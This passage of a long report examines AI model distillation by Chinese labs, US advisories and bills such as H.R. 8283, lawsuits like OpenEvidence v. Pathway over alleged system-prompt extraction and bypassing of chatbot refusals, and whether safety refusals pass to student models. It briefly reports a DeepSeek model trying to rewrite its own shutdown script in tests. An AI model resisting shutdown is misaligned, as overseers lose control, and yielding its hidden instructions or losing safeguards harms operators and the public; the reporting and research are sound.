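| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | To improve Qwen's software engineering and customer service dialogue, among other things |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Reasoning and coding for its M2 model |
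| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and agentic functions for Step 4 |
| Z.AI, also known as Zhipu | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Billions of tokens by mid-2026 |

The dates in the DeepSeek entry conflict with its list of models. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek did issue later versions of both its models, so the agencies may have combined several campaigns into one entry, but that would not fit their dates either. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems are a reason for caution about the advisory's details, but they do not show that the distillation did not happen.

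Two days later Anthropic published much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It now accused seven China-based laboratories of distilling Claude, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Сизов (2026) reports a total of nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*. Anthropic attributed 151 million of these, made between May and July 2026, to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is about nine times as many as in the three campaigns it reported in February combined, and they came from far fewer accounts, a little over 3,500.

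Two committees of the House of Representatives published a joint report on November 20 about why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their seven-month investigation also covered unauthorised distillation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees asked for documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. One finding was that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

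The committees' report is not independent evidence on that point. In the report, which the House Homeland Security Committee also publishes, the two chairmen cite "federal investigations" for the claim that Chinese developers harvested American outputs, and they list the September advisory among their sources. They also consulted AI developers and received classified briefings, and part of the report is classified. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the evidence comes from the government's own intelligence and how much from the companies that complained.

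### Denials, and what American laboratories did themselves

DeepSeek had already answered a similar accusation about OpenAI's models. Its researchers said in their paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, that they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs. They acknowledged that the web pages collected for the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A model can learn a good deal from another this way without anyone opening a false account. But collecting web pages does not explain 150,000 exchanges with Claude, if Anthropic has attributed them correctly.

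Another reply is that American laboratories are in no position to complain. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that they face lawsuits from media organisations and artists who say the companies trained on their work without permission or payment. Anthropic settled a claim by book authors over its library of pirated books, whereas a distiller can say that it paid for the answers it collected.

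This limits the arguments open to an American laboratory, though it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place. A developer that defends its own training on unlicensed books as fair use cannot easily claim that training on unlicensed text is wrong in itself. It needs a more specific objection, such as the false accounts, the broken terms of service or the fact that the distiller sells a competing chatbot. Judge Alsup's ruling for Anthropic does not rule out the objection about competition, since the authors who sued did not sell chatbots.

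Calling distillation "theft" also requires an argument. The Institute for Law & AI complains that people often assume distillation is a form of theft when they discuss it. Anthropic still has Claude after a distiller has finished, and the weights never leave its servers. It may lose customers and its lead over competitors, but the law lets rivals take both by many other means. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a commentator named Qian, who thinks such beliefs are shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

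### How much of a rival's ability came from Claude?

A count of exchanges shows how much a company collected, but not how much its model learned. The company may have thrown many of the answers away, or used them to test a product instead of training one. To measure the effect properly, the accused companies would have to train the same model twice, with and without the answers, and compare the results, and only they could do this for their own models.

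Experiments give a rough idea of what distillation can achieve. In the Microsoft team's test, plain training on GPT-5-Chat's answers barely improved the largest student. Anthropic ran its own test, which 许 describes in the Chinese news article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A student trained on the full written-out reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. With summaries of the reasoning instead, it scored 71.8%. The large gap between full reasoning and summaries explains why distillers want the full reasoning. Measuring the total gain from distillation would also require the student's score before it was trained on any of Claude's work.

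The volume of text does not settle the matter either. DeepSeek says it pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even a hundred billion tokens from American models would be under 1% of that. But the later rounds of training that teach a model to reason and use tools need far less text, so a modest amount of good material may matter a lot there.

The three agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development, "not merely a supplement", and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because heavy use shows only that a company found Claude's answers worth paying for, and the company may have spent far more on its own research. Representative Pat Harrigan told Johnson that rivals can "distill and steal" for 5 to 10% of what American companies spend, but the article gives no calculation behind the figure.

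The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. How much distillation saved the company remains unknown.

American outputs probably improved several of these models, since the companies would hardly have kept paying for something useless. It is unclear whether the outputs added a few points on a coding test or closed most of the gap with the leading models. Anthropic has an interest in showing that the benefit was large, because it argues that its rivals' progress depends "in significant part" on extraction and uses this to support export controls on chips.

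### Anthropic's changes of October 2026

On October 12, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported early evidence that it had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the figure refers to tokens of Claude's reasoning, so it does not mean that distillers get 90% fewer ordinary answers. Anthropic also repeated its worry that distilled models reach the public without equally strong safeguards.

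许 describes three kinds of change:

1. Anthropic restricted access to the reasoning. Holders of API accounts opened after August 31, 2026 can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation on certain models, and older Claude models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones.
2. It added classifiers that detect and block attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic puts their false-positive rate below 0.1%.
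3. It made repeated attempts expensive, with tighter usage limits and charges for blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

Anthropic's measures against distillation also affect legitimate customers. Some developers have to rewrite their software, and customers still pay for requests that Anthropic blocks by mistake. If the 0.1% applies to each request, Anthropic could wrongly block up to a thousand of every million innocent requests. Anthropic says it has also given up meaningful revenue, because the distillers were paying customers who bought trillions of tokens.

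These changes may eventually produce better evidence about how much distillation matters. If the accused companies depended on Claude's reasoning, their next models should improve more slowly. But the evidence will be hard to interpret, because distillers can turn to other American models, as Anthropic warns. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that comments by David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government intervention.

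### What H.R. 8283 would prohibit

The main bill on distillation is H.R. 8283, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on April 15, 2026. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) is about a "model extraction attack". This means extracting a closed American model's capabilities without authority in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model, where the querying does at least one of three things:

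1. It gets around technical, contractual or geographic restrictions, or identity checks.
2. It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
3. It breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train or improve another model.

The third condition is by far the broadest. A foreign company that opened an account in its own name, paid its bills and then trained a model on the answers would meet it if the terms forbade such training. Officials may infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, timing and concentration on particular abilities. They would not have to decide whether copyright protects the outputs or whether training on them is fair use.

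The bill has no exception for research or interoperability. It excludes training that complies with the model's terms, that the owner has expressly authorised or that falls "within a permitted exception", a phrase it does not define. A distiller might argue that fair use is a permitted exception, but the phrase appears between two references to the owner's permission and more probably means exceptions that the owner allows.

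A developer could therefore decide, through its terms of use, what conduct exposes a foreign company to sanctions. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy group that otherwise favors the bill, objects that its definition is too broad and relies heavily on terms of service. European law takes nearly the opposite approach to ordinary software, because the Software Directive voids terms that forbid customers from observing and testing a program. If a rule like the bill's third condition had applied to software in general, it would have covered World Programming's use of the SAS Learning Edition.

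The bill applies only to foreign persons and entities. Companies based in China or Russia are "entities of concern" from the start, and any other foreign person becomes one by carrying out a model extraction attack. A British university laboratory that distilled Claude against its terms, to study whether the student model still refused dangerous requests, could end up on the same public list as Alibaba, while an American start-up that did so to build a rival product would not. The bill does not amend copyright law or give developers a new right to sue, so Anthropic would need another legal claim against an American distiller.

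Nor does it set a fine or prison term for distillation itself. Its penalties work through lists and sanctions:

- The State Department would have 180 days to identify those responsible and would publish their names for up to five years.
- A committee of officials would vote on adding companies to the Entity List, the US export blacklist. Exporters need a licence to send American goods or technology to a company on it.
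- The President could freeze the companies' property in the United States and ban dealings with them. Anyone who wilfully broke those sanctions would risk a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison under an existing statute.

The required vote on the Entity List would cover only attacks that occur after the State Department finishes its assessment. The campaigns of 2024 to 2026 would not trigger a vote, though the President could still impose sanctions over them.

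The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 22. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that this version would cost $35 million from 2026 to 2031 and affect very few additional people and companies. In June, Huizenga offered much the same text as an amendment to a larger bill, but with the Commerce Department in charge of the list instead of the State Department (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Congress had still not passed H.R. 8283 in mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged it to do so. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

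### Voluntary standards and the export blacklist

The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides unveiled in October 2026, is much milder. According to Johnson, it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models. That may be the most useful part of the bill, since H.R. 8283 leaves much of the definition to each company's terms. The bill appeared to have made no further progress by early December, and it too will lapse with the current Congress.

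Zhou reports that section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would bar the Defense Department from using certain Chinese models, along with "derivative models" substantially derived from them, including by distillation. An American company that distilled a model from DeepSeek could therefore lose military customers. The provision was still a proposal in mid-October.

The government could put the accused companies on the Entity List without waiting for Congress. Officials nearly added DeepSeek before President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in May 2026, but the White House was worried about relations with Beijing, as Collins reported in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (2026). They proposed listing DeepSeek for allegedly helping China's military and intelligence services, not for distillation. Zhou found that the government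 had listed no company over distillation by mid-October, and Hansen was still calling for such listings a month later.

Anthropic argues that extraction on this scale needs advanced chips, so cutting off the supply of chips should limit it. But adding a company to the Entity List may not be enough. Zhipu was already on the list when, according to the three agencies, it took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

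## OpenEvidence v. Pathway: contract, trade secret and access claims

H.R. 8283 would not give developers a right to sue, so a developer that wants to sue a distiller must find a claim in existing law. A copyright claim would be difficult. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright mostly does not protect a model's outputs and weights, because people do not write them as they write a program. According to Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a newsletter article for software developers, OpenAI also gives users whatever rights exist in ChatGPT's answers, so it could hardly accuse a user of infringing them.

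In February 2025 OpenEvidence, a medical AI company in Massachusetts, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical. It relied mainly on contract, trade secret and computer-access law, and did not claim infringement. A developer would probably bring the same claims against a distiller.

### The queries and the five claims

OpenEvidence's chatbot uses medical research to answer doctors' questions. It follows a system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions for every conversation. The public could ask two questions a week. American health professionals could ask as many as they liked once they entered their National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number that the federal government issues.

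According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie registered in September 2024 with the number of a real practitioner in Florida. That November he allegedly entered dozens of queries that mixed medical questions with requests for the chatbot's instructions. OpenEvidence sent a warning letter in December and says Pathway tried to regain access afterwards.

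Pathway gave a different account in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It said that Mullie had no American number because he was a licensed Canadian doctor, and that he had signed up under his own name. It also said that he spent 15 minutes talking to the chatbot, which kept replying that his requests were outside its scope. Pathway added that an OpenEvidence engineer had posed as a doctor to get into Pathway's product.

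| Claim | What OpenEvidence alleged | How Pathway answered |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Pathway took the system prompt, or threatened to | OpenEvidence never said what the secret was, and a failed attempt takes nothing |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Mullie got into its computers with a false credential, and blocking Pathway cost over $5,000 | The site was open to the public, and the queries damaged nothing |
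| Breach of contract | He impersonated a professional and tried to get around technical protections, which the terms of use forbid | Visitors could use the site without accepting the terms, and OpenEvidence lost nothing |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act | He bypassed the identity check and the chatbot's refusals to reach protected software | He logged in and typed questions, as any user does |
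| Massachusetts unfair competition law | Taking the prompt was an unfair business practice | The facts alleged did not support this claim either |

No judge ruled on these claims. In August 2025 Doximity, which OpenEvidence was suing separately, announced that it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case that October but kept the right to refile it, and planned to pursue the allegations in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It also settled a third suit, over its terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). Doximity had asked the judge to dismiss the case against it. In November, two rivals accused OpenEvidence of using the courts for "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v.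 Doximity, Inc. et al*.

Mullie allegedly wanted text that the chatbot was supposed to withhold, whereas a distiller usually wants the answers it gives to everyone. OpenEvidence made much the same distinction. It called a model's ordinary outputs "the proper subject of benchmarking", meaning comparison with one's own product, and likened this to a soda maker tasting a rival's drink. Training a model on those outputs goes well beyond tasting, but a developer that accepts this analogy will struggle to argue that its ordinary answers are secret. The distillers who tried to extract Claude's full reasoning, which Anthropic restricts, did something closer to what OpenEvidence alleged.

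No developer appears to have sued over distillation itself by early December 2026. *License to Distill*, from the investment firm Variant, treats a claim by Anthropic against a distiller as hypothetical. Developers do sue each other over other kinds of secret, as xAI did when it sued OpenAI over information from former xAI employees. A California judge dismissed that case in June 2026, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

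### Are the terms of use enforceable?

Breach of contract is the most obvious claim against a distiller. Legal Layer reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and SpaceXAI all forbid customers from using outputs to build a competing model. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic has already accused the Chinese laboratories of breaking its terms, which prohibit harvesting Claude's answers. OpenEvidence's terms were worded in an older style. Hrdy, in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, quotes a clause under which no part of its content may be "reverse engineered or included in other software".

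Henderson teaches computer science and public affairs at Princeton, and Lemley is the Stanford law professor who wrote about *Google v. Oracle* with Samuelson. They found in 2025 that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, though some had suspended accounts. They doubt that courts would enforce the terms that prohibit competition.

One reason is that a user may never have agreed to the terms. American courts generally enforce terms that a user had to click to accept, and refuse to enforce terms that are merely posted on a website. Pathway made this argument because anyone could question OpenEvidence's chatbot without an account. The argument would do little to help the companies accused of distilling Claude, because Anthropic makes people accept its terms when they open an account, as Henderson and Lemley note.

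A bigger gap is that a contract binds only the parties to it. If a customer posts a collection of ChatGPT's answers online, OpenAI may have a claim against that customer, but a company that trains on the collection has promised OpenAI nothing. The same applies to the OpenAI answers that DeepSeek said it had picked up from web pages.

Henderson and Lemley also think a developer would find it hard to prove its losses, because it claims no ownership of the answers. That seems too pessimistic when the distiller is a direct competitor, since the Fourth Circuit upheld a very large award against World Programming for breaking a software licence. Their argument about competition is stronger. Courts usually let a company refuse to deal with a rival, but they are more suspicious when it deals only with customers who agree not to compete. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), the Fourth Circuit refused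 to enforce a software copyright because the licence banned customers from making competing software for 99 years. But *Lasercomb* provides a defence to a copyright claim, so a distiller facing only a contract claim would need another legal basis for the same objection.

The best reply to Henderson and Lemley is that a developer can ask for a promise without owning the text. A consultant may ask a client not to use her advice to set up a rival consultancy, even if every fact in the advice is public. Legal Layer similarly distinguishes someone who buys a product, and may take it apart, from a customer of an AI service, who never owns anything and receives the answers on stated conditions.

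This reply is persuasive when two companies have bargained over the condition. It is weaker when a developer imposes the same standard terms on hundreds of millions of people, because the promise restricts nearly everyone who might want to use the text, much as a copyright would. Terms that would fail in court can also deter researchers who cannot afford to challenge them. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses voiding problematic terms by law and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones.

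### When copyright law displaces a contract

Even if a contract is valid, federal copyright law may preempt, or displace, a claim for breaching it, because contract law is state law. Under express preemption, section 301(a) of the Copyright Act displaces state-law claims equivalent to copyright. To decide whether a claim is equivalent, most courts ask whether it requires proof of something that infringement does not, and whether that makes it a different kind of claim. Under conflict preemption, a court may also find that enforcing the contract would obstruct what Congress wanted copyright to achieve.

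*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the leading case for enforcement. ProCD sold a telephone directory on disc under a licence that banned commercial use, and Matthew Zeidenberg put the listings online for paying customers. Copyright probably did not protect the listings. Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit enforced the licence anyway, reasoning that a copyright restricts everyone while a contract affects only the people who agree to it. If ChatGPT's answers have no copyright, a court that follows *ProCD* would very probably enforce a ban on using them to train rivals.

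In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit went further and enforced a licence that banned reverse engineering. Under that approach, a distiller that had agreed not to study a model could not defend itself by showing that copyright law would otherwise have allowed it to.

The Second Circuit took a different view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius ran a website where fans typed out song lyrics. It did not own the lyrics, but its terms banned copying the transcriptions, and it accused Google of showing them in search results. The court held that copyright law displaced the contract claim because Genius was in effect trying to control reproduction.

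*Genius* is less like distillation than Henderson and Lemley think. They consider the two situations almost exactly the same, but Google allegedly showed the public the same words that Genius had published, whereas a distiller trains on a model's answers and sells a model that writes its own. A developer could argue that its clause only bars customers from using the text to build a competitor and leaves them free to copy and publish it. The distiller would answer that nobody can train on text without copying it. The Second Circuit might well agree with the distiller, but its decision in *Genius* was an unpublished order and does not bind later panels.

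In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge Alsup used conflict preemption. Bright Data had collected public posts from the social network X and sold the data. X did not own its users' posts, so it sued under its terms of use. Alsup wrote that X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system". He found three conflicts with federal law:

- X wanted to exclude people from posts that it had only a non-exclusive licence to use.
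- Its terms would have taken away everyone's right to rely on fair use.
- It was claiming control over material, such as user names and likes, that Congress had left free.

Henderson and Lemley think a no-distillation clause has all these faults. They add that it would deny rivals the fair use defence that developers rely on for their own training. But Alsup said he was not dealing with a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies, and an AI laboratory that buys millions of answers is sophisticated, even if it did not negotiate its terms. Bright Data also took pages that anyone could read, while the companies Anthropic accuses needed accounts.

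The outcome therefore depends partly on where the developer sues. The Seventh Circuit would probably enforce the clause, and the Second Circuit might not. Henderson and Lemley say that the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has "perhaps" rejected *ProCD*.

They expect terms about responsible use to hold up better than terms about competition, because a ban on writing malicious code, for example, protects public safety and has little to do with copying. A developer who wants to preserve safeguards might therefore do better to allow distillation on condition that the student model refuses the same dangerous requests. A judge would find it harder to call this condition a private copyright, unless it was so strict that it shut out competitors anyway.

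An interoperability purpose is not a defence to breach of contract, because a judge asks only whether the customer kept the promise. It can support an argument for preemption. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the Fifth Circuit held that copyright law displaced a Louisiana statute that allowed software licences to ban decompiling. A company that needed to study a program to make a compatible product could argue that such a ban prohibits what *Sega* allows. A distiller could make this argument only if *Sega* covers distillation.

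### Can a public chatbot keep a trade secret?

AI companies often turn to trade secret law because they have few other intellectual property rights, lawyers told Law360 (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*). The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Someone who acquires the secret by improper means is liable. Reverse engineering is a proper means. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court described it as a fair and honest way to discover a secret.

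OpenEvidence's system prompt was hidden, but James Grimmelmann of Cornell said in Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) that getting a model to reveal its prompt is a "competitive sport" and that such prompts are "not deep secrets". Pathway pointed out that Anthropic publishes its own system prompts. Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, asked whether a company that releases a chatbot to the public has taken reasonable steps to keep its prompt secret. She did not think standard terms of use put ordinary users under a duty of confidentiality.

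Ordinary answers are a much weaker candidate for trade secret protection. A developer cannot keep an answer secret from the customer who receives it, and Legal Layer accepts that the secret would have to be something behind the answers, such as the weights or the model's learned behaviour. The weights are secret, but a distiller does not acquire them. An owner would have a better trade secret claim against techniques that recover parts of the model itself. Henderson and Lemley cite research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who worked out the exact values of some of a closed model's layers from its outputs.

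*Compulife v. Newman* is the best case for the developer. Compulife ran a public website that gave life insurance quotes from a database, and a competitor used bots to collect tens of millions of quotes. The Eleventh Circuit held that the database could still be a trade secret even though anyone could get a single quote, because no person could gather so many by hand. After further proceedings, the same court upheld a finding of liability in 2024.

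A developer would argue that a model's behaviour is like Compulife's database and that each answer reveals a small part of it. *Legal Layer* favours this argument but admits its main weakness, which is that Compulife's competitor rebuilt the database record by record, while a distiller estimates how a system behaves by watching it. That sounds like the reverse engineering that the statute permits. *Legal Layer* also says that no court has tested the comparison. The distiller seems to have the stronger argument where it collected ordinary answers, because any customer can see how the model behaves. The developer has a better case where the distiller collected reasoning that the developer takes steps to withhold, as Anthropic does with Claude's.

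### Are false accounts improper means?

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lists misrepresentation, along with theft, bribery and electronic espionage, among the improper means of acquiring a trade secret. Lying about one's identity to open an account fits that description fairly well. The intellectual property lawyer Fabio Marino told Bloomberg Law that someone with legitimate access who just asks the right questions could argue there was no misappropriation. Stolen credentials could defeat that argument and were probably the strongest part of OpenEvidence's case.

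The defendant must still have used the lie to obtain a secret. Mullie could have asked two of his questions on the public version without identifying himself, and Pathway says he learned nothing from any of his questions. Deception mattered more for a company in China that used false accounts to reach Claude, because it could not have bought the same access honestly from Anthropic. But if it received only ordinary answers that were not secret, the deception does not make them secret.

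Breaking the terms of use without lying is harder to classify. Hrdy notes that some courts treat a knowing breach as improper by definition. Legal Layer calls such a breach strong evidence of impropriety, and offers developers a clause declaring that any breach is "use of the Services by improper means". It also takes seriously the objection that Congress chose to permit reverse engineering and a company should not be able to undo that choice with a standard-form contract. A judge would not have to accept the company's label, though the clause could help show that the distiller knew the rules.

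Trade secret law has no separate defence for interoperability. There is little need for one, because a company may reverse engineer a product it has obtained honestly for any purpose, including making a compatible or competing product. If the company used improper means to take a secret, wanting to make a compatible product does not excuse it.

### Computer access after Van Buren

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is an anti-hacking law that also allows civil suits. It covers people who use a computer without authorisation and people who exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds their access only by entering a part of the computer that is closed to them. A police officer had searched a licence plate database in return for money, which his department's rules forbade. He had not exceeded his access, because he was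 entitled to use the database. The Court thus rejected the reading website owners had relied on when they argued that anyone who broke a site's terms had exceeded their access.

A customer who opens an account honestly and trains a rival model on the answers therefore does not violate the CFAA, whatever the terms of use say. Henderson and Lemley think the same is true of someone who gets a chatbot to produce what it was trained to withhold, because asking a question is not much like breaking a password. Others think that getting around a model's refusals might sometimes violate it.

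False accounts raise a different question, because the developer may never have authorised the user. Pathway Medical relied on *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit doubted that the CFAA applies to public websites. That argument helps little if the distiller needed an account. The clearest violation would be returning after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA, but it found a violation where a company evaded a block to continue after Facebook had told it to stop. OpenEvidence's allegation that Pathway came back after the warning letter was meant to fit this pattern.

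A developer suing under the CFAA must also prove "damage" or "loss", which the Court in *Van Buren* described as technological harms, such as corrupted files. The developer may be able to count the cost of investigating false accounts, as OpenEvidence tried to do, but probably not the customers it lost to the student model. An interoperability purpose makes no difference to the claim, which depends on whether the user was allowed to access the system.

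### Section 1201 and its exception for interoperability

Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, bans bypassing a technological measure, such as encryption or a password, that controls access to a copyrighted work. A developer suing under it would first have to show that the measure controlled access to such a work. OpenEvidence named both its software and its chatbot's answers as copyrighted works, but the answers may have no copyright.

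It would then have to show that the distiller bypassed something. According to Pathway Medical, the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that trick prompts do not count as circumvention, because a system cannot distinguish them from ordinary ones. Pathway also cited a Massachusetts federal court's ruling that entering a valid username and password without permission is not circumvention. A distiller that used false accounts would make the same argument.

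The anti-circumvention claim is the only federal claim with an express exception for interoperability. Under section 1201(f), a person who has lawfully obtained the right to use a copy of a program may bypass access controls on it to find the elements needed to make an independently created program work with other programs. Finding those elements must be the "sole purpose", the information must not already be readily available, and the act must not infringe copyright. The statute defines interoperability as the ability of programs to exchange information and use it.

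Accolade's work on the Genesis would easily fit this exception. A distiller would have trouble with nearly every part of it. The customer of an online model has no copy of the program, and the student model replaces the teacher rather than exchanging information with it. Even if a distiller wanted software written for Claude to run on its own model, it would need the format for sending requests to Claude and receiving replies, which Anthropic publishes for its customers, and not millions of Claude's answers.

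## Whether safeguards pass from a model to its rival

A developer could allow rivals to distil its model on condition that the student model refuses the same dangerous requests, but this condition makes sense only if distillation can pass on refusals. Anthropic doubts that distillation usually does this, though it reported no test. Other researchers have run tests since 2023, mostly on small models whose weights anyone can download. Distillation made some student models safer and others less safe.

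### Safeguards in a model and around it

A distiller gets only the teacher model's text, not its safety-tuned weights, filters or account checks. That text shows the effects of some safeguards but not others.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | What a distiller's data can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned refusals and warnings | The model's weights | The wording of every refusal the distiller receives |
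| The operator's hidden instructions | Text added to each conversation | Answers the model wrote under those instructions |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Software outside the model | Nothing, or a notice that the developer blocked the request |
| Identity checks, usage limits and bans | The developer's account system | Nothing |

The safeguards a provider runs around a model can make it much safer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, rates the model alone as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, but calls its safety superior when the company's risk control system is added. In late 2026 Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek now requires one approval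 for offering a model online and another for publishing its weights. This distinction is sensible because people who download the weights do not get the filters.

Tuned refusals can pass to a student, but this depends first on what the distiller asks. Training on text reduces the student's average error in predicting the teacher's answers. If a share $s$ of the answers are refusals, the average has two parts:

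$$L_{\text{text}} = (1-s)\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + s\,L_{\text{refusals}}$$

$L_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the student's average error on the ordinary answers and $L_{\text{refusals}}$ is its average error on the refusals. If the distiller asks only for computer code, $s$ is close to zero and almost nothing in the training rewards refusing. The student may still refuse some requests because its developer safety-tuned it earlier. But the training changes the weights behind those refusals, and the data contains almost no refusals that would help preserve the behavior.

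The effect on safety therefore depends on the student's starting point as well as the teacher. Training on the outputs of a teacher with strong safeguards will probably make a model fresh from pre-training safer, since it has few safeguards to lose. The same training can remove some safeguards from a model that has already had safety tuning.

### Students that learned to refuse

The earliest evidence that a model's caution passes to models trained on its outputs comes from Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, on up to 150 million tokens of publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. Models trained on more of this text produced toxic language less often on the RealToxicityPrompts test. They also learned ChatGPT's way of declining questionable requests.

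The same student models gained little of ChatGPT's factual knowledge. On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. LLaMA reached 27 when it was trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions of exactly that kind. The students copied ChatGPT's manner, including its caution, without its ability, whereas Anthropic fears that rivals will copy a model's ability without its caution. But the test of caution measured toxic language rather than help with weapons or hacking, and LLaMA had no safety tuning to lose.

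Better evidence comes from DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released smaller Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on R1's outputs. Nobody disputed DeepSeek's right to distil R1, because DeepSeek owned it. Outside researchers could test the distilled models and train them further.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) gave five of these students 1,033 harmful prompts from four public collections. Llama Guard, an automated judge, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers then had R1 write new answers to about 41,000 harmful requests, each accompanied by a written safety policy. GPT-4o scored the results, and the researchers kept 1,000 of the top-scoring ones. They trained the students on these examples, which included R1's reasoning about the policy.

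| Student | Ordinary safety-tuned version | DeepSeek's student of R1 | The same student after the 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 81.6% | 35.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.7% | 45.4% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 55.7% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.5% | 64.5% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.0% | 68.4% | 96.1% |

*Share of safe answers, averaged over the four collections. The number in each model's name is its number of weights in billions.*

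R1 was the teacher both times. Students trained on DeepSeek's original selection of R1's outputs often gave unsafe answers, but further training on 1,000 carefully chosen outputs made the same students safer than the ordinary versions. This is strong evidence that a student's caution depends on which of the teacher's answers it is trained on. The extra training took only 45 minutes on eight graphics processors for the 8B model, and the five students lost an average of 1.1 points on reasoning tests.

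The first two columns of figures are weaker evidence that distillation removes a model's caution, because they do not compare the same model before and after distillation. The ordinary versions had safety tuning that DeepSeek's starting models may have lacked.

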